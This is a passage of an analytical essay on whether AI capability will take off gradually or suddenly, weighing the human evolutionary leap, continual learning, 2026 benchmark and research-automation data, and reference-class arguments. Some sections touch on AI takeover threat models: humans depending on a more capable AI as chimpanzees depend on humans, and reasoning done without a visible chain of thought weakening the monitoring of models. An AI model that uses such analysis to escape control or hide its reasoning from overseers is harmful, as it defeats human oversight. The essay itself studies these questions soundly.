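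Patel gives the example of writing an essay with a model. Its suggestions are bad for the first four paragraphs and improve once it has seen how he rewrites them, but it forgets his preferences when the session ends. *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* replies that he could give the model a collection of earlier rewrites at the start. This is a crude form of lasting memory, and developers can improve it in small steps with longer context windows and better notes. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the field now treats continual learning this way, as a matter of managing what is in the context.

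Byrnes thinks people need more than good notes. *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, which he published in March 2026, argues that a model can't acquire the ability to learn continually by imitating people who have it. Lasting learning would have to come from a program that repeatedly gathers data and trains the model on it. The program would have to turn a day's work into useful training examples and add them without damaging what the model already knew. That is difficult, but a developer could run it monthly, then weekly, then daily.

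A simple model shows how much gradual improvement could matter. Suppose that a system learns one unit of useful know-how a week and keeps a fraction *r* of its total from each week to the next. After a year it has

(1 − *r*^52) ÷ (1 − *r*)

units, and in the long run it approaches 1 ÷ (1 − *r*).

| Know-how kept from week to week | Units after one year | Units in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
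| 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 10 | 10 |
| 99% | 41 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 51 | 1,000 |

Each improvement makes the system more valuable, so a company has reason to sell every version. The last improvement eventually brings a tenfold gain but adds only about a quarter in the first year, because the system needs time to learn enough to fill its better memory. Even a sudden breakthrough in memory would therefore improve a single system gradually.

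They might still come quickly enough to disrupt safety work. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a conference keynote, says that AIs capable of continual learning may soon be widely used. It warns that many methods of evaluating and aligning AI assume a model that doesn't change, so a test done before a model is deployed may be a poor guide to the same model six months later.

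### Copies that pool their findings

Developers can run many copies of one model at the same time. If a thousand copies each learned something different and shared it perfectly, they could collect in about nine hours what one copy would learn in a year. No human society has shared knowledge this well, because every child has to learn to read and every new employee has to learn the job.

The copies would need somewhere to store their findings and a reliable way to decide which ones to keep. Developers already use language models to write training examples for other models. But without good selection, the copies would also share their mistakes. Byrnes cites the misleading AI-generated pictures that have filled image searches as an example of AIs producing things faster than people can check them.

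Checking matters more as the copies build longer chains of results. If each step is right 99 percent of the time and depends on all those before it, the chance that a chain of 100 steps contains no errors is

0.99^100 = 37%

If the copies catch and correct nine out of ten errors, the reliability of each step rises from 99 to 99.9 percent, and the chance of completing 100 steps without an uncorrected error rises from 37 to 90 percent. They can then complete about 1,000 steps, ten times as many, before that chance falls back to 37 percent. A fairly small gain in judgment could therefore greatly increase how much they discover, much as a small gain in copying accuracy could have started cumulative culture.

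Developers can still add this judgment gradually. People can check the AIs' work at first and hand over more of the checking as the AIs improve. Progress should also come earlier in mathematics and programming, where software can test many results, than in law or strategy. The result would be a soft takeoff that proceeds field by field, with many visible effects along the way.

Byrnes doubts that it will stay so orderly, because people use the same general judgment across subjects and can recognise a bad argument even in a field they have only recently begun to study. He therefore expects a future advance to give AI this ability in every field, though he would bet on the transition taking longer than a single training run. He suggests a couple of years, which is shorter than the doubling period in Christiano's test but still long enough for people to notice.

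### AI as the researcher

When AIs do AI research, the missing ingredient is whatever part of the work still needs a person. Suppose that AI can do a share *s* of the work in almost no time and people do the rest at their usual speed. Research then goes

1 ÷ (1 − *s*)

times as fast, or twice as fast at 50 percent, ten times at 90 percent and a hundred times at 99 percent. The rise is steep at the end but has no jump, provided that AI takes over the work a little at a time. To match the 120,000-fold difference between culture and evolution in Pope's estimate, AI would have to take over all but about a thousandth of one percent.

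Mowshowitz accepts that automation will probably proceed role by role but doesn't find this very comforting. He thinks years in which AIs speed up the work could lead to months in which people are mostly uninvolved. He also asks why an AI that matched human researchers, but ran faster and in many copies, wouldn't speed up research by several orders of magnitude. One possible answer is that experiments and chips would still take time, as in Davidson's model.

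Culture changed what our ancestors learned without letting them redesign the brain that did the learning. As Pope argues, the human leap is therefore a poor guide to how fast self-improving AI would progress. But the lack of a precedent doesn't make a fast takeoff less likely.

The automation of AI research, one candidate for AI's version of the leap, is already happening gradually. In 2025, Byrnes expected language models to remain research aids, comparable to search engines and code libraries. By 2026, Christiano was warning that AI had started to automate AI research. The next section discusses measurements of how much faster research has become.

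### A more brain-like design

A new AI design would resemble the human leap most closely, because current AI could be missing a single idea about how to learn. In 2025, Byrnes predicted that language models would never become superintelligent and that someone would eventually find a very different method that works more like the brain. This method is the "simple(ish) core of intelligence" whose existence he infers from human beings.

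Byrnes bases the inference mainly on the cortex, which has about 100 million similar units with roughly six layers each. He thinks it starts out almost random and learns nearly everything it knows. The instructions for building it must fit in some 25,000 genes that also describe the rest of the body. Yet this one design supports everything people do, and a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot within hours. Byrnes admits that nobody knows how the cortex works, and that simulations based on current theories are toys.

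He expects the new method to need surprisingly little computation, perhaps a thousandth of what developers used for leading language models in 2022. He thinks that once it did anything impressive, researchers would need between zero and 30 person-years of work to reach superintelligence. By his account, *AI 2027* puts the same step at millions of person-years. He thinks the transition would take two years at most and that a single training run might be enough. Companies would hardly have begun to use the new AI by then, so world output wouldn't double first. He guessed that the method was 5 to 25 years away.

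The transition is so short in his forecast because he thinks most of the difficulty comes before it. Language models easily get a great deal of human knowledge by imitating text. A brain-like AI would have to work things out for itself, like AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. By the time it could do anything that language models couldn't, it would already have nearly all the necessary parts.

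In the discussion of this forecast, a critic argued that developers would mix the new design with imitation learning. An early version could then learn from far more human writing than any person could read. It would be useful before anyone had perfected it, and developers could add it to existing products, which would spread its effects over a longer period. Byrnes doubted that imitation would help, since a person who automatically repeated whatever she heard would probably understand less. He added that a mixture no better than a language model wouldn't contradict his forecast, which covers only the time after the new design does something that language models can't.

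His answer is weaker if the mixture is slightly better than a language model, because companies would sell it and his short transition would have to begin with that product. The critic also pointed out that a simple idea can take a long time to develop. The core of a language model would fit in a 30-page guide, but researchers needed years to get from there to current systems.

Human evolution offers some support to both sides. Every stage of the brain's evolution had to work, so there should be many working designs between a simple brain and a human one. But engineers who copy a finished brain may not go through those intermediate designs. Someone who copies a modern steam engine part by part may have nothing that runs until the last part is in place, even though inventors developed the engine through a series of simpler working machines.

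The largest disagreement is about how efficient the first working version would be. The critic used Go to estimate how much more computation an AI needs to go from a skilled player, about 2 standard deviations above the average, to a strongly superhuman one at about 7.5. If a tenfold increase in computation adds *g* standard deviations, the AI needs

10^(5.5/*g*)

times as much. AlphaZero gained perhaps two to four standard deviations for each tenfold increase. The critic expected about 1.2 in practice for AIs near the level of the best humans.

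| Gain from ten times the computation | Extra computation needed | Time at fivefold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 standard deviations | 24 times | 2 years |
| 2 standard deviations | 560 times | 4 years |
| 1.2 standard deviations | 38,000 times | 6.6 years |

These times apply if the first skilled version already uses as much computation as developers can afford. If that version is a thousand times less efficient than the brain, as the critic thinks likely, developers would have to wait for more chips or better algorithms, and people would have years to notice. But if Byrnes is right about how little computation the new method needs, 560 times that amount would be only about half of what GPT-4's training used in 2022, so developers would already own enough chips when the first version worked.

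## What AI progress to 2026 shows about sudden jumps

At fivefold growth a year, the computation behind leading AI models triples nearly nine times in six years. Humans have about three times as many neurons as chimpanzees, so each tripling is a similar increase in scale. If a modest increase in size can suddenly produce a much more capable mind, AI developers have had many chances to see it happen.

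### Abilities that seemed to come from nowhere

Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that language models improve very predictably as they grow. They measured *loss*, which is lower the better a model predicts the next piece of text. With computation used as efficiently as possible, the loss followed

loss ∝ computation^(−0.05)

Ten times as much computation therefore lowers the loss by about 11 percent, and the curve had no sudden drop.

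The particular abilities people want from a model, however, looked much less regular than its loss. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They collected tasks on which small models did no better than guessing and larger ones did well. GPT-3, for example, could hardly add three-digit numbers until it had about 13 billion parameters. This sounds a lot like the chimpanzee argument, since developers had scaled up existing models and got new abilities.

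Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the choice of metric. A test that requires an exact answer gives no credit for a sum with one wrong digit. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, GPT-3's arithmetic scores improved smoothly with model size. More than 92 percent of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

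Later work found that scoring doesn't explain every sudden jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) reported that on some tasks models performed at chance until their loss fell below a certain level, even under smoother metrics. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) had already reported small networks abruptly learning to continue repeated patterns. Both results are compatible with Christiano's claim, which is about the usefulness of the world's best AI, not about individual networks.

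### A task of thirty-two steps

Steady progress can look sudden even without an odd scoring rule. Suppose a task has 32 steps, the AI gets each step right with probability *p*, and one uncorrected mistake ruins the result. The chance of success is then *p*^32.

| Reliability per step | Success on the whole task | Steps a person would have to fix | Length of task the AI completes half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
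| 80% | 0.08% | 6.4 | 3 steps |
| 90% | 3% | 3.2 | 7 steps |
| 95% | 19% | 1.6 | 14 steps |
| 98% | 52% | 0.6 | 34 steps |
| 99% | 72% | 0.3 | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 97% | 0.03 | 693 steps |

Raising an AI's reliability on each step from 90 to 98 percent can raise its chance of completing a job with many steps from 3 to 52 percent. Calling this jump a mirage would be a mistake for someone who wants to hand over the whole job, because the AI would now succeed about half the time instead of almost never.

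But the third column falls smoothly as reliability rises. A person working with an AI that gets 90 percent of steps right has to fix about three steps and doesn't have to do the other 29. The weaker AI is already worth paying for, as Christiano would expect, and the jump matters only when nobody checks the AI's work. The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that the AI never notices its own, so it may make long tasks look harder than they are.

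### Time horizons

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes a measure close to the one in the last column of that table. A model's *50 percent time horizon* is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50 percent chance of completing. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4 (released March 2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (released August 2025). That is a 61-fold increase in 29 months, or a doubling about every five months.

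The time horizon has been doubling faster in recent years. In January, METR estimated that it had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the whole series since 2019. A correction in March cut recent values by up to 20 percent, and later estimates from Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute put the doubling time at about four months. Epoch AI looks for acceleration in the logarithm of the horizon, so steady doubling appears as a straight line and doesn't count as acceleration.

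METR's most recent figures are hard to use. METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, has a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned in May 2026 that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. When a model succeeds on most of the longest tasks, the estimate depends on how one extends the curve beyond them. A real leap could therefore have happened since the spring without showing up on METR's chart.

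### One acceleration in Epoch's index

Single benchmarks have the same problem, since most become too easy within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. Its Capabilities Index avoids this by combining many benchmarks. Epoch uses results from models tested on several benchmarks to estimate how hard each benchmark is, then gives every model one score. Globaia, which charts the index, explains that the scale is arbitrary. It puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only the differences between scores are meaningful.

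The pace of progress on this index nearly doubled in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15, though Epoch AI warns that the data from before 2023 are very uncertain. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI later estimated that the best score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since the first of these models appeared in September 2024. Models without such training gained 6 points a year.

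So a new idea in training changed the rate of progress, but no release scored far from the trend. Epoch gave GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, a score of 167. Extending the trend from GPT-5 at 14 or 15 points a year gives 165 or 166. By Grace's measure, a ten-year discontinuity would require a single release to gain 140 points, while the total gain from GPT-4 to Astra was about 41.

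This is good evidence against a large jump in whatever the benchmarks measure. It is weaker evidence about generality, because an index can miss an ability that few of its tests require. Toddlers and chimpanzees had the same average score on Herrmann and colleagues' physical tasks, so an index built from those tasks would have missed what distinguished humans.

### Benchmarks that jumped

ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to testing generality. It puts an AI into a game-like environment it has never seen, with no instructions, and the AI has to work out the rules and the goal. People solve essentially all the environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.5 percent, by Claude Opus 4.6. In July Claude Opus 5 reached 30 percent, and in September GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 percent.

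As with the 32-step effect, the scoring can account for the shape of this rise, but probably not for all of its speed. If each environment were a chain of 32 equally hard steps, the three scores would correspond to error rates of about 15, 3.7 and 1.4 percent per step, a tenfold fall in under six months. At METR's pace, with the horizon doubling every four months, the error rate would have fallen less than threefold in that time. It might also matter that developers knew about the test and could work on the skills it needs.

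The standard version of the test removes the model's own reasoning after every move so that models from different companies compete on equal terms, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. When Astra could keep its reasoning from one move to the next, it scored 99.9 percent and used fewer moves than the typical human tester on 96 percent of the levels. This small change to what the same model could remember cut its failures from more than a third to almost none.

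That is a small overhang, and Yudkowsky's side can fairly cite it. But an overhang lasts only as long as people overlook the missing ingredient, and in this case the ingredient was obvious and OpenAI had it ready on the day of release.

The rise in mathematics was nearly as steep. On Tier 4 of FrontierMath, Epoch's set of research-level problems, the best score was about 5 percent in July 2025. Fourteen months later Astra scored 97.6 percent and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to the technology outlet QbitAI. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because the first was on 50 problems and the second on a corrected set of 43. Epoch had found errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. But the corrections can't account for most of a gap that large.

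In *‘No one is prepared for the consequences’*, Business Today reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned of "further capability jumps of equal or larger magnitude". On broader tests, Astra doesn't look like much of a jump. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra only matched Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's model of the same month, on its composite index, but cost about 40 percent as much per task. In long office assignments, Astra was about 90 Elo points ahead of OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which by the chess formula means winning about 63 percent of comparisons. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, it scored 72.6 percent, up from 65.7.

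The next release was ordinary too. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims gains of 5 to 9 points over the September model on several tests of professional and scientific work, two of them at less than a third of the cost. Price may matter more than the scores. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports that the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol matched the September Astra on Artificial Analysis's index at $1.01 a task instead of $6.24, a sixfold fall in eleven weeks. Falling prices are one way a smooth technical trend could reach the rest of the economy.

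### Two results that are harder to explain away

A model's *chain of thought* is the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Without one, it has to do all its thinking inside the network. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that Astra's 50 percent horizon without a chain of thought is probably 15 to 40 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that models could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra therefore seems to have arrived three or four years earlier than they predicted.

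That would be a discontinuity by Grace's definition, although well short of the ten years that AI Impacts required before counting one. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly all the tasks, and the researchers' full range runs from 8 minutes to an hour. The UK's AI Security Institute got a similar figure, 30 minutes, from mathematics alone. Monitoring a model's written reasoning is one of the main ways to check what it is doing, so a jump here matters for safety even if customers never notice it.

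The other result is Claude Fable 5.2's score of 64.9 percent at controlling a simulated two-armed robot. Fable 5.1, released about two months earlier, had scored 27.6 percent, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. The gain on a difficult programming test was smaller, from 56.3 to 69.9 percent. Mowshowitz, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, quotes Anthropic's claim that the robot-control skill extends to tasks the model was never explicitly trained on. Fable also beat most systems built specifically to control robots.

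This is the closest parallel in the record of AI progress to a brain that evolved for chipping flint and turned out to be good at something else. The evidence is one benchmark, mostly in simulation, and the word "explicitly" doesn't rule out a lot of related training. Still, the result should slightly surprise a forecaster who believes that AI abilities grow only where developers select for them.

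### How much faster is AI research?

A jump in AI research would matter more than any of these. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had built an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI's agents put in 3.1 workdays for every eight hours of human labour, up from less than one in June, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). The agents rarely did any high-level planning, and people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that took four to eight hours.

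Workdays measure only effort, and many agents can put effort into a bad experiment. OpenAI also expects bottlenecks from computing power and from the tasks that are hardest to automate. It expects those tasks to take up more of its researchers' time as agents do the rest.

Anthropic's index of research automation has risen even faster. The company said in September that Claude "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, though its own models made the ratings. Yet in July Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 was "not close to substituting" for its scientists and engineers and had not dramatically accelerated progress. In September it also found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress, according to its system card for Claude Opus 5.5.

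Both can be true, because even if AI did 26 percent of the work instantly, research would go only 1.35 times as fast.

By November this had become an open dispute. METR estimated that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and possibly by as much as 3 times. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz argues that, given this estimate, Anthropic can't confidently say its models remain below its threshold for autonomy. METR's figure refers to an unreleased model that is somewhat more capable than the one on sale, so METR and Anthropic weren't assessing quite the same model. But Mowshowitz seems right that Anthropic can't be confident, because 1.9 is so close to 2 and the estimate is so uncertain.

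*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI decided GPT-6.2 Astra meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, the first model it has released that does. The company also said in September that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*.

Christiano's 2021 example began with a roughly twofold research speed-up, and each further doubling took half as long as the last. Whether the real process follows this pattern depends on how much harder each improvement is than the one before. If each doubling needs *h* times as much work as the one before but researchers work twice as fast, it takes *h*/2 times as long.

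| Work needed compared with the previous doubling | Months for the next four doublings | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 6, 3, 1.5, 0.8 | All further doublings fit into one year |
| 1.5 times | 6, 4.5, 3.4, 2.5 | They fit into two years |
| 1.8 times | 6, 5.4, 4.9, 4.4 | They fit into five years |
| 2.5 times | 6, 7.5, 9.4, 11.7 | Each takes longer than the last |

Nobody has a good measurement of *h*, and the initial six-month figure is Christiano's illustration. In the last row, the feedback loop can't sustain itself, but research still becomes sixteen times faster in just under three years, which could feel a lot like a takeoff to people living through it.

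Epoch's index doesn't show the acceleration so far. Astra's score is only a point or two above the trend, well within the uncertainty. Perhaps improvements are getting harder to find about as fast as AI speeds up the search for them. Or perhaps the speed-up is too recent to show in the index, since the model that METR assessed hasn't been released yet.

### The doubling test in 2026

World output is still growing at about 3 percent a year, far too slowly to double in four years, as Christiano's test for a soft takeoff requires. The test hasn't ruled out a soft takeoff, because output hasn't doubled in a single year either, but the time left for a four-year doubling depends on when the first one-year doubling comes.

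| First year in which output doubles | Ordinary years among the four before | Growth needed in each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 2024, 2025, 2026 | 83% |
| 2029 | 2025, 2026 | 37% |
| 2030 | 2026 | 25% |
| 2031 | None | 19% |

Someone who expects an explosion in 2028 has more or less ruled out a soft takeoff by this definition, even if companies sell many useful products before then. An explosion in 2031 would count as soft only if the world economy started growing at about 19 percent a year in 2027, several times faster than it does now.

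Business adoption is further along. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) reports that the share of American firms using AI, as measured by a question in a Census Bureau survey, rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months. At that rate the share would double in about two years and four months, well under Christiano's four years. But it can double only twice more before nearly every firm uses AI, and it counts a firm that uses AI to write a newsletter the same as one that uses AI to run a factory.

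AI has been slower to affect profits. McKinsey found in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40 percent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect from AI on operating profit stayed at 37 percent.

Christiano should expect figures like these early in a soft takeoff. They also fit Yudkowsky's claim that output figures lag far behind what AI can do, so they are very weak evidence about who is right.

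### What each side predicted

The best evidence for Christiano's view is how AI has entered AI research. He expected AI to be mediocre at this work before it was great at it. Agents now write code and run experiments while people choose the direction, and companies pay heavily for this long before the agents can do the whole job. Yudkowsky's view is compatible with this, since AI may not yet have crossed the threshold he worries about, which could be lasting memory or a more brain-like design, for example. But the evidence still favors Christiano's view, because it predicted this pattern rather than only allowing for it.

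The sharp rises on ARC-AGI-3 and in robot control fit Yudkowsky's view somewhat better, because he expects small technical changes to produce large gains in ability. They also fit Christiano's view, as long as the total usefulness of the best AI doesn't jump in a similar way. Smooth scaling laws don't favor either view, because Yudkowsky can accept that the loss falls smoothly and still ask what an AI can do once the loss is low enough.

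In their 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky gave at least a 16 percent chance to an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Christiano settled on about 8 percent. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-level results, each having solved five of the six problems. Taken at face value, this should double the odds a forecaster gives to Yudkowsky's side, because he thought the result twice as likely. A forecaster who had given hard takeoff a one-in-three chance would move to even odds.

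A single contest is too little evidence for that conclusion. Both men thought gold unlikely, and their bet was about how fast AI would improve at mathematics, not whether it would skip intermediate stages. It didn't skip them in this case, since Google DeepMind's systems had reached the silver standard a year earlier, one point short of gold.

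## How much weight one evolutionary case can carry

The human leap happened only once, and nobody can rerun it. People use it to support three different claims, and it is much better evidence for some than for others.

The most modest claim is that a small change can produce a large leap in ability. One case is enough to show that this is possible, provided the change in the brain was small and caused the leap. The evidence on brains and culture only partly supports those conditions. Even if they hold, the case shows what natural selection could do with neurons. A similar leap in AI would still require a comparable step within reach of developers' methods.

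A bolder claim is that AI is likely to make such a leap. Someone who argues this has to show that the human leap would have been surprising if intelligence improved smoothly, and that whatever made that leap sudden also applies to AI.

People also compare humans' possible future relationship to AI with chimpanzees' relationship to humans. Chimpanzees survive largely because people let them, and humans might one day depend on AI in the same way. This comparison depends on whether greater intelligence generally brings control. It has little to do with takeoff speed, since AI could gain such control through decades of small steps.

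### Chimpanzees and leopards

*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, an online essay its author calls "underinformed musings", looks for other pairs of species that could test the chimpanzee-to-human analogy. It points out that chimpanzees live alongside leopards and lions without controlling them, and that the big cats sometimes kill chimpanzees. Its author knows of no pattern in which the cleverest animal in an area controls the local ecosystem. Humans may therefore dominate because they crossed some dividing line, and the essay leaves open whether another such line separates humans from future AI.

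The leopard case is a good counterexample to the simple rule that the smarter animal wins, but it is weaker evidence about the point at which intelligence becomes far more useful. One commenter suggests that this happens once an animal can make better weapons than other animals grow, and that a bow and arrow would be enough. If so, the threshold depends partly on the animal's surroundings. In a world where animals already had projectile weapons, a human-sized brain might not have been a net advantage.

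Another commenter argues that a species either accumulates knowledge or doesn't, so AI could differ from people only in speed. But speed alone could matter a great deal. A participant in the same discussion imagines being awake only one day a month while everyone else lives as usual, and expects to be overwhelmed after a few of those days.

There is also an objection from game theory. Chess has a winner and a loser, but many real conflicts leave both sides worse off if they fight. In a model by the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price, animals compete for something worth *V*, and losing a fight costs *C*. If *C* is larger than *V*, the share of animals that fight settles at

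*V* ÷ *C*

In the hawk-dove model, if winning the prize adds 2 to an animal's payoff and an injury subtracts 10, one animal in five fights and the others back down. The model doesn't include intelligence, but it assumes that each side can hurt the other, and chimpanzees can do very little to hurt humanity. The model therefore gives people some reason to expect coexistence with a more capable AI only while they can still make conflict harmful to it.

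### Reference class tennis

People often estimate how likely an event is by looking at similar past cases, called a *reference class*. AI resembles many things in some respects, so each side can choose cases that support its forecast. Yudkowsky calls the resulting exchange "reference class tennis" in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*.

| Case | Suggests | Why AI might be similar | Why it might not be |
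|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial Revolution | Soft takeoff | Many inventions changed the whole economy | People still did all the inventing |
| Chess engines | Soft takeoff | Software improved steadily for decades | Chess is one narrow task |
| Nuclear weapons | Hard takeoff | Nothing worked until several parts were in place | The threshold came from the physics of chain reactions |
| AlphaGo | Hard takeoff | A leading AI laboratory trained it | Few people had invested much in Go programs |
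| Human leap | Hard takeoff | Humans are the clearest example of general minds | Evolution wasn't selecting for usefulness |

Astral Codex Ten parodies the exchange with two arguments, that AI will be slow because its metal case is like a turtle's shell, and that AI will be fast because it is dangerous, like a tiger.

Both sides can claim AlphaGo as evidence. Gwern Branwen, whom Astral Codex Ten quotes, grants that a trend drawn through the ratings of earlier Go programs can make AlphaGo look ordinary. But he adds that the older method had stalled, and that programs using it alone were still far weaker than human champions in 2021.

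Hanson put the human leap in his own reference class. He counted four occasions on which growth moved to a much faster rate.

| Beginning of | What doubled | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | Brain size | 34 million years |
| Humans | Population | 230,000 years |
| Farming | Population | 860 years |
| Industry | World economy | 58 years at first, 15 years later |

By these figures, each new doubling time was about 57 to 270 times shorter than the one before, using the later figure for industry. Hanson extrapolated that the next doubling time would be one to two weeks. Dividing 15 years by the same factors gives between three weeks and three months, so the estimate depends on the method. It also assumes that the sizes of brains, populations and economies measure one process.

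Yudkowsky said that if he had to pick a comparison, he would group self-improving AI with the origin of life and the beginning of human design. Another LessWrong writer preferred to group it with prophecies of a new world, none of which had come true. Yudkowsky complained that people will know which comparison was right only after the event.

Past cases can support a forecast when there are many of them and they resemble the next one as closely as they resemble each other. Yudkowsky's example is a group of Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before. When researchers asked when they usually finished, the students said one day before. A forecast for their next essay should use that answer rather than their plans. There is no comparable record of civilisations building AI.

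Hanson replied that he had offered many arguments besides this projection. He added that everyone reasons with abstractions, and that what matters is how well grounded each one is. This is fair, because "recursive self-improvement" was itself an abstraction without clear examples at the time.

### Modelling the causes

Yudkowsky instead asks what produced each past trend. In 2013 he listed growth curves that seem to contradict each other. For example, exponentially more computing power brought chess programs only steady gains in rating, while Intel's exponentially growing investment brought exponentially better chips. He argued that these curves are all true at once and describe different processes, so one good model should be able to account for all of them. In his view, a forecaster shouldn't treat them as random samples and ask which kind is most common.

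The gradual improvement of chess engines had at least two causes, better hardware and better programming. Deep Blue, the program that beat the world champion in 1997, had a rating of around 2,700 and ran on hardware capable of 11.8 billion operations a second. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, had a rating of 3,202 with 2.4 billion. By the chess rating formula, the newer program would score about 95 percent against Deep Blue while using a fifth of the computing power. With a model that separates the two causes, a forecaster can ask what would happen if AI took over the programming.

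Yudkowsky also applied this reasoning to the inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecasts from Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Suppose the doubling takes 18 months because human engineers need that long. If the engineers thought a million times faster, they could do 18 months of thinking in 47 seconds, and nobody should expect the old schedule to continue. Astral Codex Ten notes that other constraints would then determine the pace. Factories and experiments are obvious candidates. But unlike an extended trend line, a model of the causes could include these constraints.

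Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, was sympathetic but complained that someone who wants to avoid analogies should stop bringing up chimpanzees, which Yudkowsky did "quite a lot". Alexander also thought Christiano had shown that the chimpanzee case shouldn't carry much weight.

His complaint is only partly right. Yudkowsky can, without contradicting himself, cite humans to show that a small addition to a brain may produce very wide abilities, because that is a claim about causes. He can also use them as a counterexample when someone assumes that an almost finished technology must have at least a tenth of the finished version's impact. But neither argument shows how often leaps occur. To estimate a probability, Yudkowsky needs the causal model he asks for, and he can't yet say what the crucial addition to the human brain was.

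### A worked example

Bayes' theorem shows how much the human leap could change a forecast. Suppose that, before considering human evolution, a forecaster gives hard takeoff a 30 percent chance. Suppose also that evolution would have had a 90 percent chance of producing a human-like leap if intelligence inherently improves in jumps, and a chance *q* if it improves smoothly. For simplicity, treat hard takeoff and inherent jumps as the same thing. After taking the human leap into account, the chance of hard takeoff is

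(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × *q*)

The last column of the table assumes an additional 50 percent chance that brains tell us nothing about AI. All these numbers are illustrative.

| Chance of a human-like leap if intelligence improves smoothly (*q*) | Chance of hard takeoff if evolution is a good guide | Chance if it may be no guide at all |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79% | 55% |
| 25% | 61% | 45% |
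| 50% | 44% | 37% |
| 90% | 30% | 30% |

In the bottom row, the leap was equally likely either way, so it doesn't change the forecast. Christiano's limit on the update amounts to a minimum value for *q*. If that minimum is 50 percent, the forecaster's final probability should be no higher than 44 percent.

Someone who can't choose between 10, 50 and 90 percent for *q* should average those three values, which gives 50 percent for *q* and 44 percent for hard takeoff. Averaging the three resulting probabilities of hard takeoff instead gives 51 percent. That would be a mistake because, if intelligence improves smoothly, the leap is itself evidence for the higher values of *q*.

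The starting probability matters just as much. A forecaster influenced by how rarely past technologies made large jumps might begin at 5 percent. The human leap would raise that to 32 percent if *q* is 10 percent, but only to 9 percent if *q* is 50 percent.

The 30 percent also has to be the probability the forecaster would assign without knowing about the human leap. Christiano's estimate of about one in three already takes the leap into account, so applying the formula to his figure would count the same evidence twice. A forecaster who hears the argument again in another debate also has no reason to update again.

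The relevance of evolution depends on what one compares. Christiano objects to comparing evolution and AI development as searches for better minds, because they search for different things. Comparisons of neurons and parameters are about how the resulting minds work, while Hanson's growth rates are about their effects. A forecaster could reasonably think that evolution is a poor guide to how developers search but a fairly good one to what a larger mind can do.

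The debate may also matter less in practice than its length suggests. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo expected that fully resolving it would have few implications for AI safety work, since even the takeoff Christiano predicts is much faster than any mainstream forecast.

### Only a species that leapt can ask

The fact that blind natural selection produced human intelligence doesn't show that engineers could do it without much difficulty, because if evolution had failed on Earth, nobody would be here to discuss it. Suppose intelligent life arises on one suitable planet in ten, or on one in a million. In a large enough universe, somebody will ask how hard intelligence is to produce in either case, and everyone who asks will find that evolution succeeded on their own planet.

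Philosophers disagree about what to infer from this. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, people should reason as if they were randomly chosen from all actual observers. Both cases then predict what humans see equally well, provided that some observers exist in each. Under the *self-indication assumption*, people should reason as if they were randomly chosen from all possible observers. In this example, the easy case, where intelligence is common, has 100,000 times as many observers as the hard case, so it becomes 100,000 times more likely relative to the hard case.

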